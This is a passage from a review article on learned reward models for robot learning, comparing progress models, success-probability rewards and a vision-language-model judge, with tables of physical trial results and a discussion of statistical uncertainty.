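The progress model came within 0.2 of the time-based label on only 51% of test images, compared with 42% for the same vision-language model before this training. Still, when robots practiced new tasks in simulation using its rewards, success rose from 55.6% to 58.9%, compared with 57.4% using Robometer and 53.4% using RoboReward 8B. Training on the true reward reached 60.7%. Each result comes from a single training run, so differences of a few points could be chance.

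For the physical robots, the researchers used the reward after practice to select training data. They recorded 60 attempts at each task, scored about ten frames from each, and ranked the attempts by the average of their three highest scores. They included the best attempts several times, cut others off shortly after their best moment, and left out the worst. The policy then learned to imitate the selected data. The table shows successes in 60 test trials.

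| Task | Starting policy | Scores from the untrained model | Scores from the trained progress model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toy giraffe into a bowl | 23 | 27 | 34 |
| Can onto a cube | 26 | 19 | 33 |
| Opening a drawer | 28 | 11 | 37 |
| Pulling out a tissue | 5 | 57 | 53 |

Training with the untrained model's scores made the robot much worse at opening drawers, which shows that a bad reward can harm a robot's physical performance. The trained model's scores improved performance on all four tasks, although the seven additional successes with the can could be due to chance. The policy learned from the scores only once, so it had little opportunity to learn behavior that scored well only because of errors in the reward.

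### Success probabilities from the robot's own attempts

Time-based labels don't suit failed attempts, so Liang and colleagues added comparisons when they trained Robometer. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* that reward models trained on expert demonstrations therefore mislead robots about failures. In one of their examples, Robometer kept giving high scores after an attempt to place a bowl had gone wrong.

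Their reward model, eVTA₀, learns from a policy's own successes and failures. It estimates $p_t$, the probability that an attempt will eventually succeed given what has happened so far. These probabilities satisfy

$$p_t=\mathbb{E}[\,p_{t+1}\mid \text{history up to } t\,].$$

For example, suppose a robot has just grasped a bowl. There is a 60% chance that the grip will hold, which leads to success 90% of the time, and a 40% chance that it will slip, which leads to success 10% of the time. The probability of success is now $0.6\times0.9+0.4\times0.1=0.58$.

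This relation lets one label per attempt train every step. At the last step, the target is the observed outcome, 1 or 0. At earlier steps, the target is the prediction for the next step from a slowly updated copy of the model. The robot's reward is $p_t-1$, or −0.42 in the example. A reward of $p_t$ would encourage the robot to take longer, because every extra step would add to its total.

A failed attempt that resembles a success gets a target above zero. This makes sense if time ran out just before the robot finished, but it could also teach the model to overrate near misses.

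The probabilities describe the policy that made the attempts, so if that policy usually drops the bowl, even a good grasp will score low. Wu, Wang and colleagues therefore retrain the reward model on new attempts as the policy improves. They tested this on a physical arm that picked carrots off a moving conveyor and placed one shuttlecock on another. For each task, they had the robot make 50 practice attempts, updated the reward model and policy, and repeated the process once. For comparison, they trained a fixed reward model once on 100 attempts, the same total.

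| Test | Starting policy | Fixed reward model | Updated reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carrot, all trials | 32/50 | 36/50 | 42/50 |
| Carrot, unfamiliar conditions | 8/25 | 12/25 | 17/25 |
| Shuttlecock, all trials | 30/50 | 39/50 | 43/50 |
| Shuttlecock, unfamiliar conditions | 9/20 | 13/20 | 16/20 |

The paper's abstract reports improvements of 20% to 26% overall and 35% to 36% in unfamiliar conditions. These are percentage-point gains over a policy trained on only 20 carrot or 60 shuttlecock demonstrations. The overall gains are 31% and 43% in relative terms. Compared with the fixed reward model, the gains are 12 and 8 points, or six and four more successes in 50 trials, which could be due to chance.

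The "unfamiliar" conditions include several kinds of change. Success with differently colored shuttlecocks stayed at 9 out of 10, while success with shuttlecocks in new positions rose from 0 to 7 out of 10. The description doesn't specify whether the practice attempts included those positions. If they did, the reward model had labels from the conditions in which the researchers tested the policy.

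The physical tests also lack a policy trained directly on the success labels, so they can't show how much the learned reward added. A simulated test of long tasks includes that comparison. Training with success labels alone lowered the success rate by 1.4 points and training with Robometer lowered it by 13.8, while training with eVTA₀ raised it by 10.8.

### Six hours with a model as the judge

*Find Something You Can't Do* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses a general-purpose model, GPT-5.6 Terra, to judge each attempt. Its system, FIND, gives the model the instruction and pictures of the workspace before and after the attempt, and uses the model's verdict as the reward. The verdicts matched human labels on all 100 pairs of pictures tested, while four other models made two to five errors each. With only 100 examples, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3%.

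FIND avoids most resets by choosing tasks that suit the current scene. Its eight tasks form four reversible pairs, such as opening and closing a drawer, so the end of one task can be the start of another. The robot practices more often the tasks it has recently failed at. Its pretrained policy stays fixed, and a small network learns corrections to the movements.

In one six-hour run, the robot made 456 attempts, and a person had to rearrange the scene 30 times, usually because the robot had dropped an object in an awkward position. Over five runs, the average success rate in separate tests judged by people rose from 55% to 71.9%. The model classified 70.4% of attempts at the end of practice as successful.

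If the robots had learned to exploit the model's errors, the success rate based on the model's judgments should have been higher than the one based on people's. The small gap is therefore reassuring, but it doesn't measure the reward's error exactly, because the model and the people judged different attempts. Practice may also have included more of the hard tasks. For example, if a robot succeeds 90% of the time on four tasks and 54% on the other four, people who test all eight equally will find a success rate of 72%. But FIND's sampling rule favors harder tasks so strongly that, if every task is always possible, only 60% of practice attempts would succeed. A 70% success rate from the model would then be 10 points too high. People could measure the error directly by labeling the practice attempts that the model judged.

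### How much the physical trials establish

All of these systems used human help or true outcomes somewhere:

| Study | Labels and help before or during practice | Physical tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Singh and colleagues | 80 success images and 25 to 75 answers per task | 3 |
| Ghasemipour and colleagues | Demonstrations and regular resets, but no success labels during practice | Pushing blocks and a banana |
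| Wu, Yuan and colleagues | Demonstrations, but no success labels for the 60 scored attempts | 4 |
| Wu, Wang and colleagues | Demonstrations and the true outcome of each of 100 attempts per task | 2 |
| Fang and colleagues | 400 demonstrations, 100 labeled pairs of pictures for choosing the judge, and 30 scene repairs in the six-hour run | 8 |

The success-probability method makes better use of one label per attempt, so it doesn't solve the problem of practicing where nobody can observe success. The steps-to-go method and FIND come closer to practice without labels, but their robots stayed at prepared workspaces with a person nearby. None of these studies moved a robot from a lab to a series of homes.

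The trials are good evidence that complete systems can improve on real hardware. However, none of the four recent studies also trained a physical robot directly on human judgments of success, as Lee and colleagues did with RoboReward, so it remains unknown how much performance is lost by using a learned reward instead of a true one.

More trials on the same tasks would not show how often a method works on other tasks. Even if researchers had chosen four tasks at random and seen real improvement on all four, the share of tasks the method helps could be as low as 47%, at 95% confidence. With two tasks, it could be as low as 22%. Researchers rarely choose tasks at random, so the true uncertainty is greater.

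Longer practice could also expose errors that do not appear in the first hours. Luo, Bai and colleagues (2026) warn in their review, *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI*, that practice can reinforce a judge's mistakes, and that gains from data that robots collect on their own often level off or reverse. Detecting a reversal requires true labels, which are slow to collect. FIND's human evaluations used 160 attempts per run at each checkpoint, which would take about two hours at the pace of its six-hour run.
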